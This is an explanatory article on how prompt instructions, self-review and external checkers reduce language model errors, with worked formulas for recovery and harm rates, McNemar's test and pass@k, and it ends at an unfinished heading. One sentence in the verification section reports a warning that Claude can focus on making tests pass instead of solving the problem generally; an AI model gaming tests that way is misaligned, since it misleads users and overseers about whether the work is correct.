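# Self-correction, system-prompt instructions and external verification: how well each reduces language model errors

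## What are the ways of reducing a model's errors?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token using patterns learned in training, and no step checks the finished answer against the facts or the request. Models therefore make false statements and break instructions, usually in the same fluent prose as their correct answers. Developers can try to reduce these errors by changing the text the model receives, asking the model to check its own answer, or having something outside the model check it.

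### Two kinds of error

A *factual error* is a statement that is false or that the given source does not support. The second part of the definition matters because many applications ask the model to work only from a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality benchmarks from Google, tests for the two kinds of error separately. One benchmark tests recall of facts about the world. Another tests whether a supplied text supports every claim in a long answer, so a true claim can count as an error if the text does not contain it.

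An *instruction violation* is an output or action that breaks an explicit instruction, such as a word limit, whether or not its content is true. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), specialists rated model answers about life-cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact. Ignored word limits were among the formatting problems they reported most often, and one large commercial model failed to give the letter that a multiple-choice question asked for.

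A model can break an instruction without making a factual error, and vice versa. If a shop asks for a 50-word summary of a sleep mask, the model might write 70 accurate words, or keep to 50 but call a polyester mask silk. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a report, and the model replies that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report supports the whole reply, but the user learns almost nothing from it. The benchmark counts such replies as inaccurate, because otherwise a model could raise its score by saying very little.

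The two categories overlap when an instruction requires the model to be accurate. If the shop's rule is "cite a real study", a model that cites an invented one makes a factual error and also breaks the rule.

### How a system prompt reaches the model

A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation and that apply to every reply. A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives them as a single string of tokens. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, describes how a template joins the system message, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into this string, often with special tokens to mark where each part begins and ends. The model keeps no memory between turns, so it processes the whole conversation again for each reply, as Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains.

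When a template has no place for a system message, *PORTS* (2026), a study of how models select software tools, puts the message's text before the user's instruction. Most developers use one system message and one user message. Of the prompts that *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected from program code, 64% had two messages, and 96% of those had this arrangement.

A system prompt is more text for the model to process, and no separate program executes its rules. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* says that system instructions take precedence when they conflict with a user's, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Models tend to follow this order of precedence, but they may not always do so. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers a block of system-prompt text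 for software agents that handle payments, but warns that the block "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything" and tells developers to have a person approve each call to a tool that can move money.

### The three steps of correction

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides correction into a first answer, feedback on that answer, and a revision. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) assigns the same process to three roles. A language model drafts a response to a request, a critic reviews the draft against the request and gives feedback, and a refiner uses the request, draft and feedback to write a new draft. One model can fill all three roles, or a different system can fill each. The process can repeat until the draft passes or the budget runs out.

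*Prompt strengthening* is any attempt to reduce errors in the first answer by changing only the text given to the model, such as by adding rules, warnings or a request to check its work. *Intrinsic self-correction* and *external verification* both act on the feedback. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without new information from outside. In the standard setting, which *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) adopts, the same model generates, critiques and revises the answer without tools, correct answers or human help. External verification uses a check that brings in information the model did not produce, from a test run, a proof checker, a retrieved source or a coded rule. The *checker* is whatever judges the answer, whether a program, a source lookup, a person or another model.

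A developer can discard a failed draft and ask again from the original prompt, without showing the model what went wrong. This is called *resampling*, and it is the natural alternative to any method that asks the model to repair its draft.

Stronger prompts and self-critique overlap in practice, because a prompt can ask the model to critique its own answer within a single reply. Anthropic recommends ending a prompt with an instruction to verify the answer against stated criteria. It says this catches errors reliably, especially in coding and mathematics, but advises removing such instructions for Claude Opus 5, which checks its work unprompted and can over-verify when told to. The same guide also describes a longer version of self-critique, with separate calls for draft, review and refinement. Separate calls cost more, but they keep the first draft on record, so the developer can see whether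 the revision improved it or made it worse.

### One request through all three

The shop's system prompt asks for a summary of exactly 50 words that cites a real study supporting the product's main claim. The first draft for the sleep mask is 57 words long and cites a made-up article in a real journal.

That draft is quite realistic. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), five models released that year together invented the reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every checked detail right in only 31.8%. When the cited work was real, the models tended to give the correct first author but invent the coauthors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a similar mix of real and invented details in a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, where the fabricated citations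 always paired a real journal name with a nonexistent article title.

The shop first strengthens the prompt by adding "count the words" and "never invent a study". The next draft may well be better, with the right length and perhaps a reference that was common in the model's training data. The model may also *abstain*, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. Abstention removes the invented study but leaves the shop without a citation. In the biomedical tests, only two of the 26 models declined at all, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had the lowest fabrication rate while answering about half the time. The new draft isn't checked, so the shop will not know about a remaining fault until somebody reads the page.

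Next the shop shows the model its draft and asks it to find faults. The model can find the error in length from the draft alone, for instance by numbering the words. The draft holds no evidence of whether the study exists, so the model can only compare the reference with what it learned in training, and the same training produced the reference. It might still catch an inconsistency, such as a title about earplugs cited for a claim about masks. It might also doubt a genuine study and delete it.

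Finally, the shop runs two small programs on the model's output. The first counts 57 words. The second searches for the title in CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, the bibliographic databases that *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) used to audit citations, and finds no match. The programs detect both faults without relying on the model to check its own work.

However, each program checks only its own rule. The word counter accepts 50 words of padding, and the title lookup accepts a real study of earplugs cited for a claim about a mask, because the title exists. To catch that error, a checker must fetch the study and compare its findings with the claim. The lookup can also wrongly flag a real work that is missing from the indexes or cited under a heavily reworded title.

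### What new information enters

Many working systems fall between self-critique and a coded rule. The useful question about any of them is what enters the loop that the model did not already have. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) puts this as a formula. Let *Y* be the right answer, *s* the text so far and *o* an observation from outside, such as a search result. The information gained is

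IG = H(*Y* | *s*) − H(*Y* | *s*, *o*),

where H is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty in bits. The gain is never negative, and it can be positive even when further reasoning over the existing text adds nothing. One search result may settle what a long deliberation cannot.

Self-critique adds no outside information (*o*), but it can still help because a second pass may use information that the first pass neglected, as when a model recounts the words in a text. Much of the research on self-correction assumes that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This is plausible for a word count, but much less so for whether an obscure article exists.

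| Arrangement | What enters from outside | What it can miss in the shop's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger prompt | Nothing about the draft | Any fault, since nothing inspects the draft |
| Same model reviews the draft | Nothing | An invented study that fits the model's learned patterns |
| Second model as judge | Another model's learned patterns | An invented study that looks plausible to both |
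| Agent runs tests it wrote | The results of those tests | Any requirement the tests omit or misstate |
| Same model with a search tool | Retrieved pages | A study it never looked up, or misread |
| Coded rule or index lookup | A count or a match | Anything outside the rule |

An *LLM judge* is a second model that grades the first one's output. It may hold facts that the first model lacks, but Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, caution that correlated models may share the same error. Similarly, they note that sampling more answers can average out random mistakes but doesn't remove a shared systematic error. Models also tend to favour their own outputs, so Cheng and colleagues use two judges, one from Google and one from OpenAI. On 320 answers that people had also rated, the judges agreed with people on whether a document supported the answer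 about 76% and 72% of the time. Roughly 79% of the answers were supported, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with people more often than either judge did. Because such a judge would catch no errors, the benchmark's designers selected judges on a measure that gives equal weight to both verdicts.

*DIANOIA* (2026), a framework for systems of several cooperating models, includes a proof that a written critique with any rate of wrong approvals and wrong rejections carries less information than the true verdict. Suppose half of all drafts are faulty and the critic misjudges one in five of both the good and the faulty drafts. The true verdict then carries 1 bit of information, and the critic's verdict carries about 0.28. When the draft is code, running it against tests recovers the full bit, provided the tests are complete and always give the same result.

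That condition is the weak point of an agent that writes its own tests. The result of a run is external because the interpreter produces it. But the model chooses what to test, so if it misreads the request, the same mistake can appear in both the work and the tests. For example, if the shop counts "light-blocking" as two words and the agent's script counts it as one, a summary of the wrong length passes. Anthropic also warns that Claude can focus on making tests pass at the expense of a general solution.

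A search tool supplies outside evidence, but the model still writes the query and interprets the results, so access alone may add little. On one group of two-step questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it, before later filtering of the questions. Access to outside evidence may not be enough for people either. GhostCite, another 2026 project on invented citations, surveyed researchers: 87% said they always verify AI-generated references, but 42% admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them.

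### Rejecting a draft and explaining the fault

Checkers also differ in how much they report. Pan and colleagues distinguish scores, the simplest of which is a plain yes or no, from feedback in words. A rejection alone is enough to block a faulty summary, trigger resampling or choose among several drafts, but it gives almost no information about what to revise. Feedback in words, such as "Seven words too long; no record of the cited title", specifies what the model should change.

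A model may fail to fix an error even when it is told exactly what is wrong. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on a task close to the shop's, in which they had to reach an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. After each failed draft, a program reported the current count, the target, the number of words to add or delete and any missing phrase. The model had up to eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with a correct text in 99.6% of cases, and Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, in 1.5%. Between these extremes, size was a poor guide to success. Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.4%, while Qwen3 32B, which is four times larger, reached only 30.0%. In 84.8% of the failed runs, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly at least once. An exact checker is therefore useful mainly for stopping bad output when the model is weak at revising.

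### From self-critique to dispute

Most of these methods took shape in 2023. Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. In Chain-of-Verification, a model questions the separate claims in its draft, and in CRITIC it uses tools such as web search to critique its answer. Pan and colleagues surveyed these methods that year and were optimistic about them. Huang and colleagues soon reported that models failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and Kamoi and colleagues objected that some of the published successes relied on weak first answers or on *oracle labels*, the benchmark's correct answers, which no real user would have during correction. The debate has since narrowed. Cai and colleagues treat the negative results as findings about particular models, prompts and tasks, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*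 compares types of task and does not address whether self-correction works in general.

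## How is the effect of a correction step calculated?

A revision can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong. Researchers grade every answer before and after the revision and count the changes in each direction, because the change in overall accuracy shows only the net effect. Accuracy here is the share of questions for which the model's answer matches the benchmark's.

### The four outcomes of a revision

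Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested intrinsic self-correction on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1,319 questions and then reviewed each answer. Every question ended in one of four outcomes:

| First answer | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 186 | 44 | 230 |
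| Wrong | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |
| Total | 567 | 752 | 1,319 |

Accuracy rose from 17.4% (230 of 1,319 questions) to 43.0% (567 questions). The correction step repaired 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones, so the gain is (381 − 44) / 1,319, or 25.5 percentage points. The 186 answers that stayed right and the 708 that stayed wrong don't contribute to it.

The *recovery rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, here 381 / 1,089 = 35.0%. The *harm rate* is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong, here 44 / 230 = 19.1%. Llama therefore made a large overall gain despite the high harm rate. Zhang's scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong, so some recoveries may have fixed the format rather than the arithmetic.

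Not every study divides by the same totals. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports such changes as shares of all answers. By that measure, the 44 answers that Llama changed from right to wrong are only 3.3% of the total, because few of its answers were right to begin with.

### From two rates to a change in accuracy

Let *p* be the initial accuracy, *r* the recovery rate and *h* the harm rate. After the revision, the right answers are those that were right and survived, *p*(1 − *h*), plus those that were wrong and recovered, (1 − *p*)*r*. Subtracting the initial accuracy *p* gives

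change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*r* − *ph*.

For Llama, this is (0.8256 × 0.3499) − (0.1744 × 0.1913) = 0.2889 − 0.0334 = 0.2555, which matches the count. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) notes that the formula holds exactly for any set of answers graded by the same rule before and after a step, so it applies equally to self-critique, a second model or a test run.

Now suppose that a model with the same two rates starts at 90% accuracy. Out of 1,000 questions, it repairs 35 of its 100 wrong answers and spoils about 172 of its 900 right ones. Accuracy falls by almost 14 points, to 76.3%, because the revision step has far fewer wrong answers to repair than before and far more right answers to spoil.

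Between these two starting points lies a *break-even accuracy*, at which repairs and damage cancel out. Setting the change to zero gives

*p* = *r* / (*r* + *h*) = 0.350 / (0.350 + 0.191) ≈ 0.65.

With these rates, revision helps a model whose starting accuracy is below about 65% and hurts one that starts above it. This break-even point is fairly rough, because Zhang's 95% interval for the harm rate runs from 14.2% to 24.3%. That uncertainty alone puts the break-even point between about 71%, at the lowest harm rate, and 59%, at the highest.

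The more accurate a model is at the start, the higher its recovery rate must be relative to its harm rate. To break even, the recovery rate must equal the harm rate multiplied by *p* / (1 − *p*). This multiplier, Reitich notes, is 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and changes more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones will lose accuracy even if it corrects every error. In one of Zhang's other tests, on yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B had the same 35.0% recovery rate as the smaller Llama and a harm rate of only 5.4%, but it started at 89.3% and lost 1.1 points.

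The 90% model above is hypothetical, and a real model's rates would probably differ. In one of Reitich's tests, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again after seeing a Mistral model's worked solutions, and 27.2% of its right answers became wrong. When the models swapped roles, the harm rate was 5.8%.

The accuracy of the prediction also depends on the mix of problems. Reitich estimated a single pair of rates from arithmetic problems with different depths of nested operations and used it to predict accuracy on new problems. The average error was 0.8 points when the mix stayed the same, but 7.1 points when all the new problems had the same depth. Using separate rates for each depth reduced the 7.1-point error to 3.8 points. To predict whether revision will help, developers should therefore measure both rates on requests like those the system will receive.

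### Repeated rounds

The same bookkeeping covers a model that revises its answer several times. If the two rates stay constant, each round's accuracy follows from the one before:

*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*ₜ)*r*.

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens at the break-even accuracy. Call this limit *L* = *r* / (*r* + *h*). Subtracting *L* from both sides gives

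*p*ₜ₊₁ − *L* = (1 − *r* − *h*)(*p*ₜ − *L*),

so every round multiplies the remaining distance from the limit by the same factor. After *t* rounds,

*p*ₜ = *L* − αᵗ(*L* − *p*₀), where α = 1 − *r* − *h*.

This is the central formula of *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which calls *r* the critique score and 1 − *h* the confidence level. With Llama's rates, α is about 0.46, so each round closes a little over half of the remaining distance. The table projects accuracy over five rounds. Of the revised accuracies, only the 43.0% was measured.

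| Round | Start at 17.4% | Start at 90% | Start at 17.4%, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4% | 90.0% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 43.0% | 76.3% | 46.3% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 70.0% | 65.1% |
| 3 | 60.1% | 67.1% | 77.3% |
| 4 | 62.6% | 65.8% | 85.2% |
| 5 | 63.7% | 65.2% | 90.4% |

Without a checker, accuracy converges to 65% from both starting points, so the final accuracy doesn't depend on the initial accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this prediction by giving Llama3-8B sets of first answers that ranged from all wrong to all right, and its accuracy converged to the same level each time. They also used the results of one round of revision to predict accuracy over the next several rounds, for a selection of pairings from eight models and eight benchmarks, and the predicted curves fitted the measured ones well.

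The last column adds a perfect checker that ends the revision as soon as an answer is right. The harm rate is then zero, and the formula becomes

*p*ₜ = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ(1 − *p*₀),

which approaches 100%. On a benchmark, such a checker amounts to using oracle labels. It shows how much accuracy the model loses by revising answers that were already right.

Changing the prompt can change the limit. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, the model changed more of its right answers to wrong ones. The limit dropped below the starting accuracy, so accuracy fell toward it with each round.

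### When the rates do not stay constant

Constant rates are a strong assumption, mainly because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. It has a 70% chance of repairing each of 50 easy ones and no chance of repairing the other 50. The first round repairs 35, a recovery rate of 35%. That leaves 15 easy errors and the 50 it cannot repair, so the next round repairs only 10 or 11 of the 65, or about 16%. The recovery rate has more than halved, although the model's chance of repairing each question has not changed.

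*Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) tested code repair by giving Qwen2.5-7B faulty Python functions and having it revise each one three times, with the results of test runs on the current code. The first revision fixed 123 of 150 programs, or 82%. The second fixed only 4 of the 27 that had never been right, and the third fixed 1 of the remaining 23. At the first revision's success rate, those two rounds would have fixed nearly all 27. The second revision also broke 26 of the 123 working programs, so the share of correct programs fell from 82.0% to 67.3%.

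The derivation by Yang and colleagues also assumes that the model sees only its latest answer. If it sees the whole conversation, it may respond differently in the third round than in the first. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that, among older models, GPT-4 had lost all its debugging effectiveness by the third attempt, while a Qwen coding model kept some until the fifth.

If *r* and *h* are constant and add up to less than 1, accuracy moves steadily towards its limit without reversing. Measured accuracy is often less regular. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy seldom rose clearly after the first one or two rounds and often fluctuated. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports that when each revision automatically replaced the previous answer, Qwen3-8B's accuracy peaked in the second round and fell slightly in the third. Dips this small may be noise,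 but they are a reason to use the formula for rough planning and to measure accuracy in any later round that matters.

### Paired comparisons and McNemar's test

Many publications report only the accuracy before and after revision, so readers can't calculate how often revision repairs wrong answers or how often it spoils right ones. For example, Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers on 200 GSM8K questions after one round of self-correction. Reitich shows that the recovery rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the revision could have spoiled 8 right answers and repaired none, or spoiled 17 and repaired all 9 that were wrong.

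Keeping the results paired, question by question, solves this problem and also gives a more sensitive statistical test. If revision had no overall effect, an answer that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split. With *b* recoveries and *c* harmful changes, the statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

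*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this version of the formula to compare two ways of scoring the same test items. Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts, though some studies omit this correction. If there were no real effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The formula excludes answers that stayed right or stayed wrong because they don't show the direction of change.

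For Llama's 381 recoveries and 44 harmful changes, the statistic is 336² / 425 = 265.6, which is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Zhang's results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained to reason at length before answering, show a small decline by contrast. Its right answers on the same 1,319 questions fell from 1,220 to 1,216, with 27 recoveries and 31 harmful changes. The statistic is 3² / 58 = 0.16, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time by chance. This is not good evidence that revision made the model better or worse overall.

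However, the revision changed 58 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Phi's recovery rate was 27.3%, more than ten times its harm rate of 2.5%. Phi gained nothing because its starting accuracy of 92.5% was slightly above its break-even accuracy of about 91.5%. About half of the first attempts ran into the token limit, so the test also measured the effect of shortened reasoning.

Pairing matters most when a revision changes few answers. Suppose a revision corrects 20 wrong answers and makes 4 correct ones wrong on a 1,319-question test, raising accuracy from 90.0% to 91.2%. McNemar's statistic is 15² / 24 = 9.4, and a value that large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give about 29% and miss the effect. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a project on Yiddish language models, explains that pairing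 is more powerful because it controls for the difficulty of each item. The project uses an exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly and is safer when few answers change.

Both versions assume that the questions are independent, but repeated runs on one question are not independent. In one of the analyses by Gao and colleagues, 1,877 revised programs passed a set of extra tests, and none of them turned out to be faulty. If the programs were independent trials, this result would put the true error rate below 0.16%, with 95% confidence. But they came from only 30 tasks, and counting tasks instead of programs raises the bound to 9.5%. Running each question five times gives more precise information about those questions but does not increase the number of questions in the sample.

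### One success or every success

Some benchmarks allow several attempts at each task. For *k* attempts, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one passes, and *all-k success* is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt passes independently with probability *q*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ and all-k success is *q*ᵏ. More attempts raise pass@k and lower all-k success.

In practice, *q* is unknown. Researchers run *n* attempts, count the *c* that pass, and ask what would happen if they drew *k* of those attempts at random:

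pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

all-k success = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The pass@k estimator comes from the 2021 OpenAI paper that introduced HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The other is pass^k, the measure used in τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for customer-service agents.

Suppose a model passes 7 of 10 attempts and *k* is 3. There are 120 possible groups of three attempts. One group contains only failures, so pass@3 is 119 / 120, or 99.2%. Thirty-five contain only passes, so all-3 success is 35 / 120, or 29.2%. Putting 0.7 directly into the simpler formulas would give 97.3% and 34.3%. On average, that shortcut understates pass@k and overstates all-k success, which is why researchers prefer to count the groups.

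Researchers must calculate both measures for each task before averaging, because the overall pass rate does not determine either. For example, two models could each pass half of all single attempts. If one has a 50% chance of passing any task on each attempt, its pass@5 is 96.9% and its all-5 success is 3.1%. If the other always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest, both figures are 50%, and extra attempts do not help it.

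If revising an answer is no better than trying again, the recovery rate on a given question equals the chance of passing at the first attempt, *p*₀. The perfect-checker formula then becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₀)ᵗ⁺¹, which is pass@k for *t* + 1 attempts. So pass@k describes what a user receives only when something can recognise the passing attempt and stop there.

In the code-repair test, which lacked that check, 85.3% of the runs had produced a correct program at some point after three revisions, but only 69.3% ended with one. Counting any success would therefore overstate how often a user who receives the final version gets a correct program. All-k success is the more relevant measure for a system that has to handle the same request correctly every time, such as an agent that issues refunds.

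## Does asking a model to review its answer make it more accurate?

Much of the early evidence for self-review came from writing tasks. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model draft an answer, write feedback on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Their prompts included examples of feedback that named a specific fault and proposed a change. Across seven tasks and three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), they reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points.

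The gains depended heavily on the task. When GPT-4 had to fit 20 to 30 required words into a sentence, its score rose from 15.0% to 45.0%. On grade-school arithmetic, its score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. The largest gain, 49 points, was for dialogue replies, where evaluators chose the revised reply 74.6% of the time and the original 25.4%. That gain is the difference between the two shares, so it measures preference and not the number of errors.

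Madaan and colleagues blamed the arithmetic result on the feedback step, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. Gains rose above 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong. Kamoi and colleagues later found no successful self-correction from a prompted model's own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

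In 2026, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks, which they chose because they expected a second pass to help (*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*). Their results therefore show what self-review can do under fairly favourable conditions.

The clearest case was Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of clauses, such as "*x*₁ is true or *x*₃ is false", and the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one takes only a single pass through the list. All 234 problems in the test had solutions.

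The experiments also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. The table gives percent accuracy before and after review.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
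| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The last row combines two models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview became unavailable during the experiment, so the HLE figures come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

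Every model improved on SAT, where review changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. That figure reached 13.3% on BBEH and 9.3% on HLE. The contrast is sharper as a share of the answers that were initially right. Mistral Large lost 5 of its 81 right answers on SAT, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 17 of its 22 on HLE. Claude's HLE score still rose because it also corrected 22 of its 178 wrong answers. Because Claude started with so few right answers, many of them were probably lucky guesses, which it could easily lose by guessing again.

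The study marks two of the smaller gains, Claude's on open-ended BBEH and DeepSeek's on HLE, as statistically significant. But the McNemar statistics implied by the published percentages are about 2.5 and 3.1, below the usual threshold of 3.84.

The prompts may also confound the SAT result. The first prompt contained only a request for an assignment that satisfied all the clauses, while the review prompt included instructions for checking them one by one. Some of the gain may therefore come from better instructions, which the first prompt could have included. In practice, a developer would hardly need the model's own review for this task, since a few lines of code can check a SAT solution perfectly.

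Stav and colleagues tested whether checkability matters more generally by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score 23 BBEH subtasks on how easily someone could verify an answer and how much reasoning the task required. The average gain from review had a rank correlation of 0.65 with checkability and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Review helped most on zebra puzzles, which are logic puzzles about who owns what (+16.2 points), and on working out who is lying (+13.4). It hurt performance on movie recommendations (−4.3) and on spotting sarcasm (−3.4).

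Checkability only roughly predicts the gain on a particular task. Zebra puzzles had the largest gain, but the judges rated them below average for ease of checking. The judges gave their highest rating to a bracket-matching task, where the gain was only 3.1 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation between checkability and gain was just 0.13.

The remaining benchmarks were word games with several reasonable moves at each turn. In Codenames, a model gives a one-word clue to guide its partner to certain words on a board and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Every other model improved, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which replaced 85.0% of its clues and raised its score from 1.20 to 1.29, so frequent revision did not always lower scores. But a model that changes almost every answer is not using review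 to separate good answers from bad ones, and a developer can spot this without knowing the right answers.

### Results across 29 open-weight models

Zhang tested far more models, 29 in total, all with downloadable weights, on three benchmarks that cover reading, arithmetic and causal reasoning. A few models lack results on one benchmark or another, which leaves 82 combinations of model and task. All changes below are in percentage points.

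| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy fell in | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 20 of 28 settings | 1.7 | 60.9 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 10 of 28 settings | 25.5 | 12.1 |
| Corr2Cause | Whether stated correlations support a causal claim | 9 of 26 settings | 27.6 | 41.2 |

Most changes were much smaller than these extremes. Of the 20 losses on BoolQ, 12 were under one point. On GSM8K, accuracy moved by less than a point in 17 of the 28 settings. For a typical model in this panel, review added a second call and changed the score very little.

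Devstral 2's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 91.4%, the highest first score on that benchmark, to 30.5% after it reviewed its answers. Guessing would score about 50%, so either the model reversed most of its right answers or many of its revised answers were unreadable, which Zhang counts as wrong. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a revision fixes an answer's format and appears to have corrected its content.

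The gains on Corr2Cause are hard to interpret for a different reason. Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models began with exactly the same accuracy, 84.77%, which suggests that they all gave the same answer to nearly every question and that this answer was usually right. Qwen3-Coder-30B had the largest gain in the panel, from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the accuracy totals don't show whether it reasoned better on the second pass or moved towards the more common answer.

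All five models that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 reasoning model improved on GSM8K, by 1.6 to 6.5 points. These models reason at length before answering, as does Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which often reached the token limit on its first attempt. The second pass may therefore have helped such models partly by giving them room to finish.

### How the wording of the review prompt matters

A review prompt can make a model more or less willing to change its answer. Zhang compared five prompts on 11 models, giving the models the same first answers to the BoolQ questions with each prompt. The "neutral" prompt told the model to check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two other prompts pressed the model to keep its answer, one more firmly than the other, and two pressed it to switch.

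Average accuracy fell with all five prompts, and it fell least with the neutral one. Stronger pressure to change an answer added more harmful changes than helpful ones. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, so small differences between prompts may be noise. Any review prompt would also struggle to raise accuracy on BoolQ, because most models in the wider panel started above 80% and had few errors to correct.

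Pressure to keep the first answer can also make review useless. One of Zhang's arithmetic prompts told the model to act as a verifier and keep its previous answer unless it found a concrete contradiction. With a similar keep-or-change rule, OLMo-3-7B got 533 of 1,319 questions right both before and after review. The rule retained the first answer in 1,301 cases, including 432 where the model had made no explicit decision. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss that the review had done almost nothing.

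A cautious prompt can help when a model would otherwise make its answers worse. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems and StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes/no questions. Repeated self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and left o4-mini unchanged. The other four models, including GPT-5, became less accurate.

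A *verify-first* prompt asks the model to verify its answer before changing anything. With the original prompt, GPT-4o-mini had a harm rate of 2% and lost 6.2 points. A 2% harm rate can't cause a loss that large in one round, so the loss must have built up over several. The verify-first prompt cut the harm rate to zero and turned the loss into a gain of 0.2 points. It made almost no difference to models whose harm rates were already low.

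So the prompt stopped self-correction from lowering GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, but left it about the same as with no correction. Liu and Meng suggest that real gains require a higher recovery rate, which probably has to come from training. They also tested a rule that stops revising based on the model's confidence. It prevented the harmful rounds, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

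A model can have a low harm rate even if it judges its own answers poorly. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports a test in which a model reviewing its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones, 18 in total. In 15 of those cases, the revision gave the same correct answer anyway, and in the other three it gave a wrong one. If the model had changed its answer in all 18 cases, its accuracy would have dropped below the level without review. The sample is small, but the result gives developers a reason to be wary of prompts that make a model follow its own criticism more faithfully.

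### Predicting when a revision will pay

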